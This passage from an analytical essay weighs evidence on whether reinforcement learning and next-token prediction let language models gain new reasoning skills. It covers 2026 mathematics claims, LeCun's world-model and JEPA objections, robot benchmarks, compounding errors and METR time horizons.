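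A base model could reach the right number by luck if it has enough tries, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models solved on a test of school mathematics. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Results were similar in programming, where luck is even less plausible because the code must pass every test.

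*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern in a small model. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. The base model also solved all 29 when it could sample 64 solutions to each. Much of the improvement from short training runs came from putting the answer in the required format. Another 2,000 steps improved the reasoning modestly, raising accuracy under lenient marking from 30% to 41%.

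But a solution can be "already in the base model" in a very weak sense. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every possible text, including every correct proof, has some chance of appearing. A more useful test is whether the base model would produce the solution in a realistic number of tries. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it has only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding even once in 1,024 tries. If reinforcement learning raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the chance of success on a single try rises to 36%, through the same compounding as in the ten-token calculation. The full solution is then new for practical purposes, even though the base model could already produce each step.

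Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed something similar in an artificial language where they could check every step. Its rules replace a short string with a single letter. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". They pretrained a small transformer on text that applied one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. They made some problems hard by choosing strings whose one-rule-at-a-time solution would exceed that limit.

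On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After long reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 tries. It had learned to combine rules into shortcuts that never appeared in its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the single rules at about 12,500, so a shorter experiment would not have shown them.

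In rejection fine-tuning, the model also writes its own solutions, but training discards the failures and uses the ordinary next-token loss on the successes. The model improved faster than with GRPO at first, then stalled. The reward depended only on the final letter, so some successful solutions contained invalid steps, and the model learned to copy those too. GRPO suppressed many of these steps because it also used the failures, in which invalid steps were more common.

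Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model that had to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method under the length limit, with 16 tries each. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 tries each. The trained model also applied a simplification that training had never demonstrated or required, correctly in seven of the nine circuits where the researchers tested it. The shortcuts were new and useful procedures that no one had shown the model, though a skeptic could reply that the length limit explains much of the improvement, since the earlier model may have failed for lack of space.

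Other researchers have found gains on more realistic tasks. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that long training can enable a model to solve problems it previously couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information, and the agent then did better with two tries than the base model did with 16. But a base model with 16 tries is much easier to beat than one with the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed.

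Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 on mathematics tests by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. They found problems at the edge of each model's ability and trained it on a few solutions by a stronger teacher model before applying reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions expanded what a small model could solve. Training on solutions uses the next-token loss, so next-token prediction can also add reasoning skills if the text contains them.

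*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers the best explanation of why these results disagree. Zhang and colleagues pretrained small transformers on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved the success rate on one try but never improved pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided it used training problems just beyond the pretraining range, with 11 to 14 operations. Much easier or much harder problems helped less. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026)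 describes a similar view as the current consensus, though it cites Zhang and colleagues in support.

### How much credit belongs to next-token prediction

A finished model's abilities reflect every stage of its training, so testing it can't show what pretraining contributed. Researchers have to change the pretraining data, keep the reinforcement learning the same and compare the results.

Zhang and colleagues did this with two kinds of word problem that had the same mathematical structure but different settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. The pretraining data had many problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in the other. The researchers varied how many of these simple problems they included. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with up to 20 operations in each.

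When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve problems in that setting. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations. So the base model needed only enough simple problems about schools to connect schools with the arithmetic it already knew from zoos. Reinforcement learning could then teach it to solve difficult problems about schools.

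Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the arrangement of the pretraining data matters too. They varied how often the data contained replacements that shorten a string, and how often several of these came in a row. Models that had seen long runs of these replacements later learned the shortcuts. A model that had seen them just as often, but less often in a row, learned far fewer shortcuts. Pretraining had to include short sequences of steps, not just isolated rules.

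Both experiments support the optimists' division of labor between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but they show how much it depends on what pretraining covered. If the pretraining text lacks necessary parts of a skill, more reinforcement learning may not help. The web has simple examples from very many subjects, which may explain why the same training method works in so many fields. It probably has far fewer examples of unwritten skills, such as calming an angry customer or noticing that a machine sounds wrong.

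Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that still uses next-token prediction but on more specialized text. With the same total computing, combining mid-training and reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Developers now use mid-training widely, which makes it even harder to tell how much next-token prediction and reinforcement learning each contribute. Some gains attributed to reinforcement learning may come from text chosen to prepare models for it.

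The contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning multiply more than they add, so we should not expect to divide the credit with a figure such as "70% pretraining". In the unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing without the right pretraining, and pretraining alone did not solve the longest problems. The transformers in Zhang's experiments had only 100 million parameters and did nothing but arithmetic. Repeating the comparison at the size of Astra would require several frontier pretraining runs that differ only in their data, which would be enormously expensive.

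### Mathematics in 2026

The optimists' most impressive results are in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI, a research organization, launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

These figures are not strictly comparable. Epoch had corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems in FrontierMath as a whole, and a model could lose credit for a right answer on a flawed problem. Still, errors on that scale could explain only part of such a large rise. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, although Epoch kept some back.

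Answers to set problems are also easier to judge than claims of discovery. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the person who maintains the problem list did not know about.

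The 2026 claims are better supported. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results on long-standing open problems, following a disproof in May of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI published versions of proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI said each result cost under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Without that number, we can't estimate the success rate.

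On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a prize of $1 million. Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the 166-page proof is technically correct. But mathematicians were already close to a solution, and two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their ideas. OpenAI denies the accusation.

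A Lean check establishes that the statement written in Lean follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that this statement and its proof match the ones in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that, in OpenAI's case, they do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

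In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Many of the manuscripts came from a model it had not made public. According to Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, a Russian-language news report, authors have withdrawn or corrected some of them because of errors that affected the results. Nobody yet knows how many of the 722 claimed results are correct.

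OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. It released the model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and its disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third result is a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. That proof remains private while a committee of five physicists reviews it, so it should count for little as evidence until others can read it.

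Even if only some of these results hold up, they make it hard to argue that language models can only retrieve or slightly rearrange what people have written. Base models would be very unlikely to produce a correct proof of this length in any practical number of tries. The results are weaker evidence about whether such success will spread to work that is harder to check. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who judges it, though OpenAI has not explained in detail how it trained the model.

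Mathematicians' main complaint is that the Navier-Stokes proof is hard to understand, which a proof checker does not measure. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans". OpenAI may have put correctness first, and a later model may write more clearly. But mathematicians also explain why results are true and choose which problems deserve attention, and it is much harder to write a program that rewards those skills.

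## The objection that text leaves out the physical world

Mathematicians write down nearly everything that matters to a proof, but people rarely write down how far they can tilt a full cup before it spills. Critics of language models draw different conclusions from gaps like this. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that text alone cannot teach a model what words mean, while LeCun argues that text contains too little information for a model to learn how the physical world works.

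### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders, pretending to be the other. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

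Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Understanding an expression means finding i from e. Because a model trained on text receives only the expressions, Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the pairs. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors gave this view its slogan by calling language models "stochastic parrots", which combine words according to probabilities "without any reference to meaning".

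According to the story, a system trained on text will fail when someone needs practical help in a new situation. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Today's assistants give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They learned from plenty of web text about both, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people, so its failure may have come from narrow data. But the prediction was only part of the argument, and a defender can reply that a model may produce the right words about sticks without connecting them to any actual stick.

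Computer programs offer a cleaner test, because the meaning of a program is what it does when it runs. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on program code could not learn to execute it. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard later trained a small transformer on programs that move a robot around a grid, and found that its vectors encoded the robot's situation at each step, even though this information was not in the training text. However, the training text also included examples of each program's inputs and outputs, and Bender and Koller accept that such data can convey some meaning. The web has many similar examples, such as code posted with its output, so their argument applies less clearly to real training data than to their octopus example.

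### From structure to reference

A model can learn from text how concepts relate to one another without learning what they refer to. It may learn that orange lies between red and yellow, yet have no way to pick out an orange patch on a wall. We saw that language models recover much of the arrangement of colors and a rough map of the world's cities. These results contradict the claim that text has no information about perception, but they don't show that a model's words are connected to things.

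That connection may need very little extra data. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models text descriptions of small grid worlds, showed them what a few words such as "left" meant there, and tested them on related words such as "right". The largest version of GPT-3 could often extend the mapping to words it hadn't been shown. It did much better when the researchers rotated a whole world than when they assigned the words at random, which suggests that it was using the relations between the concepts. However, the experiment used only text descriptions, not direct contact with a physical world.

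LeCun's own recent work provides evidence with real images. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, on the text of web pages that had images, leaving the images out. They then looked for a rotation that would align its vectors with those of a separately trained image encoder. In their idealized setting, k matched pairs of images and texts are enough to determine the rotation between vectors of k numbers. In practice, they also found a rotation without any pairs, by comparing the overall shapes of the two collections of vectors. Using that rotation, the correct category was among the top five guesses for 64% of images from 100 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing and 56% for the best earlier result with language models.

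An octopus that came ashore with this kind of knowledge could work out what many words referred to by matching its map of the words to what it saw. The result is limited to what captions usually describe, and roughly matching categories is far from knowing how to use a stick. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a model that learns from text has no way to connect words to the things they refer to.

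People who have been blind from birth also learn a lot about sight through language. In a 2021 study, Judy Kim and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups gave similar explanations of why objects have the colors they do, and both expected two bananas to match in color more often than two cars. The blind participants had learned how color works without seeing it, but they had also spent their lives touching objects and moving among them, so the study doesn't show that language alone would have been enough.

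### Counting the bytes

According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun told a summit in India in February 2026 that public internet text amounts to about 10¹⁴ bytes. He said a child receives roughly as much visual information in their first four years, and that people upload that much video to YouTube in about half an hour. He concluded that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence.

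The child's total assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and that the two optic nerves have a million fibers each, with every fiber carrying one byte per second. The brain would then receive 2 megabytes per second, or 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes in total. An earlier version of the argument, which *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces, assumed ten bytes per fiber per second and less text. Under those assumptions, the child had received 50 times as much data as the largest language models. The table compares the totals from several assumptions about the eyes with LeCun's current figure for text.

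| Assumed flow through the optic nerves | Four-year total (bytes) | Ratio to 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes per second (LeCun's earlier figure) | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 11.5 |
| 2 megabytes per second | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 |
| 10 megabits per second (a high estimate from other sources) | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 0.7 |
| 1 megabit per second (a low estimate) | 7.2 × 10¹² | 0.07 |

On the low estimate, the child has received far less data than a language model trained on all of that text. The comparison also treats every byte as equally informative. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to about 8% of its size, and a similar rate would turn 10¹⁴ bytes of text into about 8 × 10¹² bytes. Video is much more redundant. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 190 megabytes per second, while a streaming service can send a good copy at about 0.6 megabytes per second, roughly 300 times less. The same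 factor wouldn't apply to the optic nerve, because the retina has already removed some redundancy, but a child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour still learns little new from it.

LeCun's answer, in the version Le copied, is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a network predicts one part of its data from another, as in next-token prediction. He has a point, because random noise has no redundancy and a network can learn nothing from it. But redundancy includes both repetition and useful structure, and only useful structure can teach a network how objects behave. Text also condenses experience. "Glass breaks when you drop it" summarizes, in fewer than 30 bytes, what thousands of people have seen.

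A child blind from birth receives almost none of these visual bytes and still grows up to be generally intelligent. So general intelligence can't require that much visual data, though touch and movement may supply something similar. Children do learn more efficiently than language models, which receive four or five orders of magnitude more language by Frank's (2023) estimate. His possible explanations include children's experience through several senses, the concepts they already have, and the social nature of their conversations.

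Developers now train many leading models on images as well as text. This weakens LeCun's conclusion about current systems, although training on images does not automatically give a model a better grasp of what they show. Balestriero and LeCun used the neighbor score from the Platonic hypothesis to measure how closely text models matched an image model in which scenes they represented as similar. The text half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on matched images and captions, scored 0.124, lower than the 0.154 scored by Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model trained on text.

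I think LeCun's better argument concerns actions rather than the number of bytes. People seldom describe the effects of each small hand movement, because their readers already know them. LeCun told the summit that agents must predict the consequences of their actions and that language models cannot do this. The claim about language models is wrong when stated this broadly, because they can learn to simulate text environments accurately. ARC Prize also found that Astra represented the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, using a shorthand it had developed itself. But those environments and games consist of symbols, and LeCun accepts that generative models suit language because it is discrete. His claim is more plausible for continuous, noisy data such as video.

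### Predicting representations instead of pixels

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose a camera in a moving car films a tree whose leaves flutter in the wind, and one pixel in the next frame is equally likely to be white or black. A network trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting gray, and doing this for every leaf produces a blur. Even a network that avoids the blur has to use some of its capacity on leaves that don't matter to the driver.

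A JEPA doesn't try to reproduce the next frame. In the version meant for planning, training has three steps:

1. An encoder E turns the current frame x into a vector, E(x).
2. A predictor P takes this vector and an action a, such as turning the wheel, and predicts the vector of the next frame.
3. Training compares the prediction with E(x′), the encoder's vector for the frame x′ that actually followed.

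The quantity to minimize is

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖² + Ω

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors. Without the second term, Ω, the encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every frame the same vector, but the vectors would then carry no information about the frames. Ω prevents this collapse, for example by requiring each number in the vector to vary across frames and to be uncorrelated with the others. The encoder can then lower its loss by encoding the road and leaving out the leaves.

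To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal, g, and searches for a sequence of actions that makes the final predicted vector as close as possible to E(g). It carries out the first action, encodes the new frame and plans again. The search uses only vectors, so the system doesn't have to generate images of the predicted outcomes.

If a JEPA's encoder can drop whatever is hard to predict, it may drop something important, such as which way a pedestrian is about to step. The blur is also no longer a decisive objection to generative models, because modern video generators draw one possible future at a time instead of averaging them all. A JEPA's remaining advantage would be efficiency. Predicting vectors doesn't guarantee that a network learns the underlying physics, just as predicting positions didn't guarantee it in the orbit experiment.

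Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta tested the idea on robots in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of actions, and then a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. In new laboratories, with no further training, arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. The researchers gave the robot images of the goal, including intermediate goals for longer tasks, so the system did not have to work out the order of the steps. Planning each action took about 16 seconds.

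### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to develop such models. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported in March 2026 that the company had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, before it had a product or any research results of its own. Shortly before the launch, LeCun and some of his future colleagues had released VL-JEPA, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that answers questions about images. It roughly matched the best conventional models with 2 billion parameters and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which is a useful gain in efficiency but not a new ability.

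The company aims to build systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics among its target industries, and notes that LeCun gave no date for a first world model. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* describes the company's approach as complementary to language models, but LeCun told the summit in India that he saw no alternative to world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he argued in Paris in July that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

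Outsiders have had little to judge so far. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new papers from LeCun's circle supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models remain brittle. In September, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, named AMI Labs as an example of the field's secrecy. The October paper by Balestriero and LeCun lists AMI Labs among its affiliations, but compares representations of images and text and doesn't test a robot.

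### A difference of degree

In *From Tokens to States*, Paul Dubois argues that LeCun has presented a matter of degree as an either-or choice. Dubois argues formally that language models are a special case of world models, and he lists what distinguishes them. A language model handles only tokens, one at a time, and works out the situation again from the text at every step instead of storing it. It also learns from raw text rather than records of actions, and it uses a transformer, which suits discrete tokens.

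Developers can relax these restrictions in stages. They can have a model predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal vector. The last stage is a JEPA that predicts the result of an action. Dubois argues that every stage before the last can still use ordinary web text. The last needs records of observations, actions and results. He estimates that there are about 10⁹ of these, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text. He agrees with LeCun that planning with such a model is the right goal and is beyond current language models.

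V-JEPA 2 suggests that the final step is smaller than those numbers imply, because its encoder learned from video without actions and only its predictor needed robot data. Dubois also suggests that each stage would be a good starting point for the next, but he has no experiment that trained a model through all the stages.

Balestriero and LeCun connect the two methods from the other direction, by showing that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA. If s_y is the score a language model gives the correct token y, its loss is

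−s_y + ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The first term rewards the model for matching its vector for the text so far to the vector of the next token. The second, a sum over all possible tokens j, prevents collapse by penalizing the model for giving every token a high score. For the broken bottle, with scores of 1, 1 and 0, the terms are −1 and 1.86, which add up to the same loss of 0.86 as before.

Balestriero and LeCun attribute the weakness of next-token prediction to matching parts of the same text. The beginning and end of one caption share an author and a style as well as a scene, so a network can lower its loss by representing the author and style. Two people's captions for one photograph share the scene but not the wording, so a network that matches them has to represent the scene. When Balestriero and LeCun trained models on the same collection of texts, the model that matched separate descriptions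 of a scene needed 21.6 million training samples to agree with an image model about as well as the next-token model did after 900 million. After 900 million samples, the matching model's agreement score was 0.184, higher than that of Qwen2.5-72B, which has over 600 times as many parameters.

That is a large gain in efficiency on one narrow measure, but a score of 0.184 out of 1 is still low, and a model that ignores wording can't write. The proof also doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, the kind LeCun wants for planning. Formal similarity between two objectives doesn't show whether knowledge learned with one of them is useful for acting in the physical world.

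### Robots that use language models

Robots provide a more direct test. A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts as a model pretrained on text and images, and is then trained on recorded demonstrations to output robot movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) output its movements as text tokens. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it could choose a toy dinosaur, although its robot data had not taught it about extinction. A version trained on the robot data, starting from random weights, performed very poorly. So pretraining on web data helped the robot act, at least by helping it recognize what people wanted.

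World-action models (WAMs) are closer to LeCun's proposal because they learn to predict future observations as well as actions, although many generate video instead of abstract vectors. A third approach uses a general AI model to control the robot without training it for the task. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026), a paper from Apple, compares all three. Its system, AMP1, is a harness that lets a general model control a robot arm and adjust its actions during the task.

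They tested AMP1 on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks that test whether a robot can recognize objects, understand relations between them and follow procedures. AMP1 succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a leading VLA and 42.9% for a leading WAM. The specialized models should have had an advantage, because the policies tested in *RoboLab* (2026) were trained further on data from the same type of arm. So large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The benchmark's public leaderboard uses 1,200 runs per model, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which compares Astra with nine specialized models on the same tasks.

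On real robots, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across 12 tasks. Bagherieh and colleagues report that a strong VLA failed 20 times as often and a strong WAM 15 times as often, which implies success rates of roughly 26% and 44%. The WAM did worse than the VLA in simulation but better on real robots, so explicitly predicting the world had no consistent advantage.

These results are evidence against the claim that models built on language prediction can't act in the physical world. They don't show that text was enough, because general models of this kind also learn from images and from reinforcement learning, and are usually much larger than the specialized ones. The harness may also explain part of the results. A robot that can look again after every movement doesn't need to predict far ahead. It can notice that a cup has slipped and try again, but trying again would not help it catch a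 falling glass.

The weakness of specialized models may come partly from how they use language. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested two VLAs and two WAMs by keeping a simulated scene the same while changing a noun in the instruction or replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence. It describes a grounding gap, in which a model encodes the instruction but the instruction doesn't control what the robot does. This could happen if the scenes in the training demonstrations usually make the task obvious, so that a model can learn to ignore the words. A general model that was never trained on those demonstrations could not have learned that shortcut from them.

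Success rates also don't measure speed. Positronic Robotics, a company that sells help with robot software, timed models moving items from one bin to another with a real arm, a common warehouse job that it describes in *Is Physical AI Ready?* (2026). The best model worked at 5% of human speed, according to the company's post *How Do You Know If a Robot Is Getting Better?*. That was in spring 2026, before AMP1, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a general model. LeCun told the summit in February that no robot could yet do what a cat can do. Moving objects on a table, with time to correct mistakes, is still much easier than chasing a mouse across a cluttered room.

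## The objection that errors accumulate token by token

LeCun has another objection, which concerns how language models write. A robot that drops a cup can pick it up and try again, but a language model adds each token to the text and cannot take it back, and everything it writes afterward depends on that token. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

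P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an e of 0.01, this is 37% for 100 tokens, 13% for 200 and 0.004% for 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this concern to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues, who pointed out that a model trained only on correct text has to continue from its own text, which may contain mistakes, once it starts writing.

### What the formula assumes

The formula only applies to tokens where an error would ruin the answer. Writing "big" instead of "large" usually does no harm, but one wrong digit can spoil a calculation. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer could ruin it, and each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer would be right 82% of the time.

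Errors are also more likely in some places than in others. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes many errors to tasks with many similar tokens, such as long sums, where attention has to pick out one digit from many nearly identical ones.

Errors are also not independent. Suppose a model loses track of the problem in one answer out of ten and gets 10% of that answer's tokens wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1%, yet 90% of its 1,000-token answers contain no errors.

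Dependence on earlier tokens can also make errors more likely. When two numbers are multiplied, the last digit of the result depends only on their last digits, so it should be easy to predict. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models often got it wrong when they wrote out the whole result, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. One possible explanation is that after making mistakes, a model continues the text as it would continue any text full of mistakes.

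The argument's most important assumption is that errors are never repaired. If a model corrected 99% of its errors, the effective error rate would fall to 0.0001, and it would succeed about 90% of the time at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens its success rate would be back to 37%, so a fixed rate of repair delays the decline but doesn't stop it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the argument and rules out repair by assuming that later tokens never bring an output closer to the right one. That assumption is reasonable for copying out a number, but in written reasoning a model can detect a mistake and redo the step.

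It is less clear whether models do this well. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for changes of approach partway through a model's reasoning on mathematics problems, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. These changes were rare and seldom improved accuracy, although prompting a model to reconsider helped when it was uncertain. The models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. Outside checks are more dependable, because a failed test shows that something is wrong with a program even if the model would not have noticed.

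### How long models work before they fail

METR (2026), a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known data on how success falls with the length of a task. Its January 2026 test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software and research. METR records or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person, has each model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's success rates, which we can write as

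P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model takes to do them.

In the January figures, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and, among models from 2025, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*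 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

These results rule out an uncorrected error rate anywhere near 1%. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens during a long task. To succeed half the time, it could make only about one uncorrected fatal error per 144,000 tokens. At a rate of 1%, almost every attempt would fail within the first 500 tokens.

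The shape of the curve is also informative. If the chance of a fatal error were the same for every minute of work, the success rate would fall as 2^(−t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. The model would then complete 80% of tasks 0.32 times as long as that horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data as of October 2026, after METR revised some of the January values. The last column is calculated from the 50% horizon.

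| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if errors were equally likely throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

All three models fail more often on short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, and less often on long ones. For a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, METR's curve gives Opus 4.5 a 37% chance of success, compared with 25% at a constant rate. This could be because models repair errors, or because some tasks of any length contain a step that the model can't do and others don't. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks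 that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length.

METR's tasks may overstate how well models cope with their own mistakes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that all of the tasks are scored automatically and that, as METR acknowledges, very few penalize a single mistake. Models can therefore recover in ways they could not after sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that on real research inside OpenAI, the tasks that models complete 80% of the time are much shorter than METR's trend implies, and that their length grew much more slowly between June and October.

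METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), summarizes the main trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models remained weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing the wrong thing to evaluate is a different kind of failure from an error at one token, and checking each step more carefully would not fix it.

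### A first step that training doesn't teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) make a stronger objection in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They argue that training can fail to produce a good next-token predictor in the first place. LeCun's formula describes a model that has learned to predict well but occasionally makes mistakes, and a program that checks the model's work and backtracks could correct them. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that writing one token at a time is no limit in principle. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a perfect next-token predictor could reproduce the writing of a careful planner.

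The cause is teacher forcing, in which pretraining always supplies the correct earlier text. The model therefore receives part of the answer while learning to produce the rest.

The test is a path-finding puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central point without meeting, and the model has to write the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the paths from point 10 are 10–37–52–81 and 10–64–23–95. The model receives the individual connections in random order, along with the start (10) and the goal (95). The puzzle is easy to solve by working backward from the goal. Only 23 leads to 95, only 64 leads to 23, and 64 connects to the start, so the answer is 10–64–23–95.

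In training, however, the model predicts 23 with 64 already in its input, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 64 and does not need the goal. It can predict every later point the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintentional cues.

The trick fails only at the first step, where 10 leads to both 37 and 64. Once the model has learned the trick, only that step could still train it to work backward. To get that step right, the model has to work backward through the whole chain internally, and a single wrong step makes the result no better than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one combination in 100,000 would work, and the loss would not fall as the model got closer to it.

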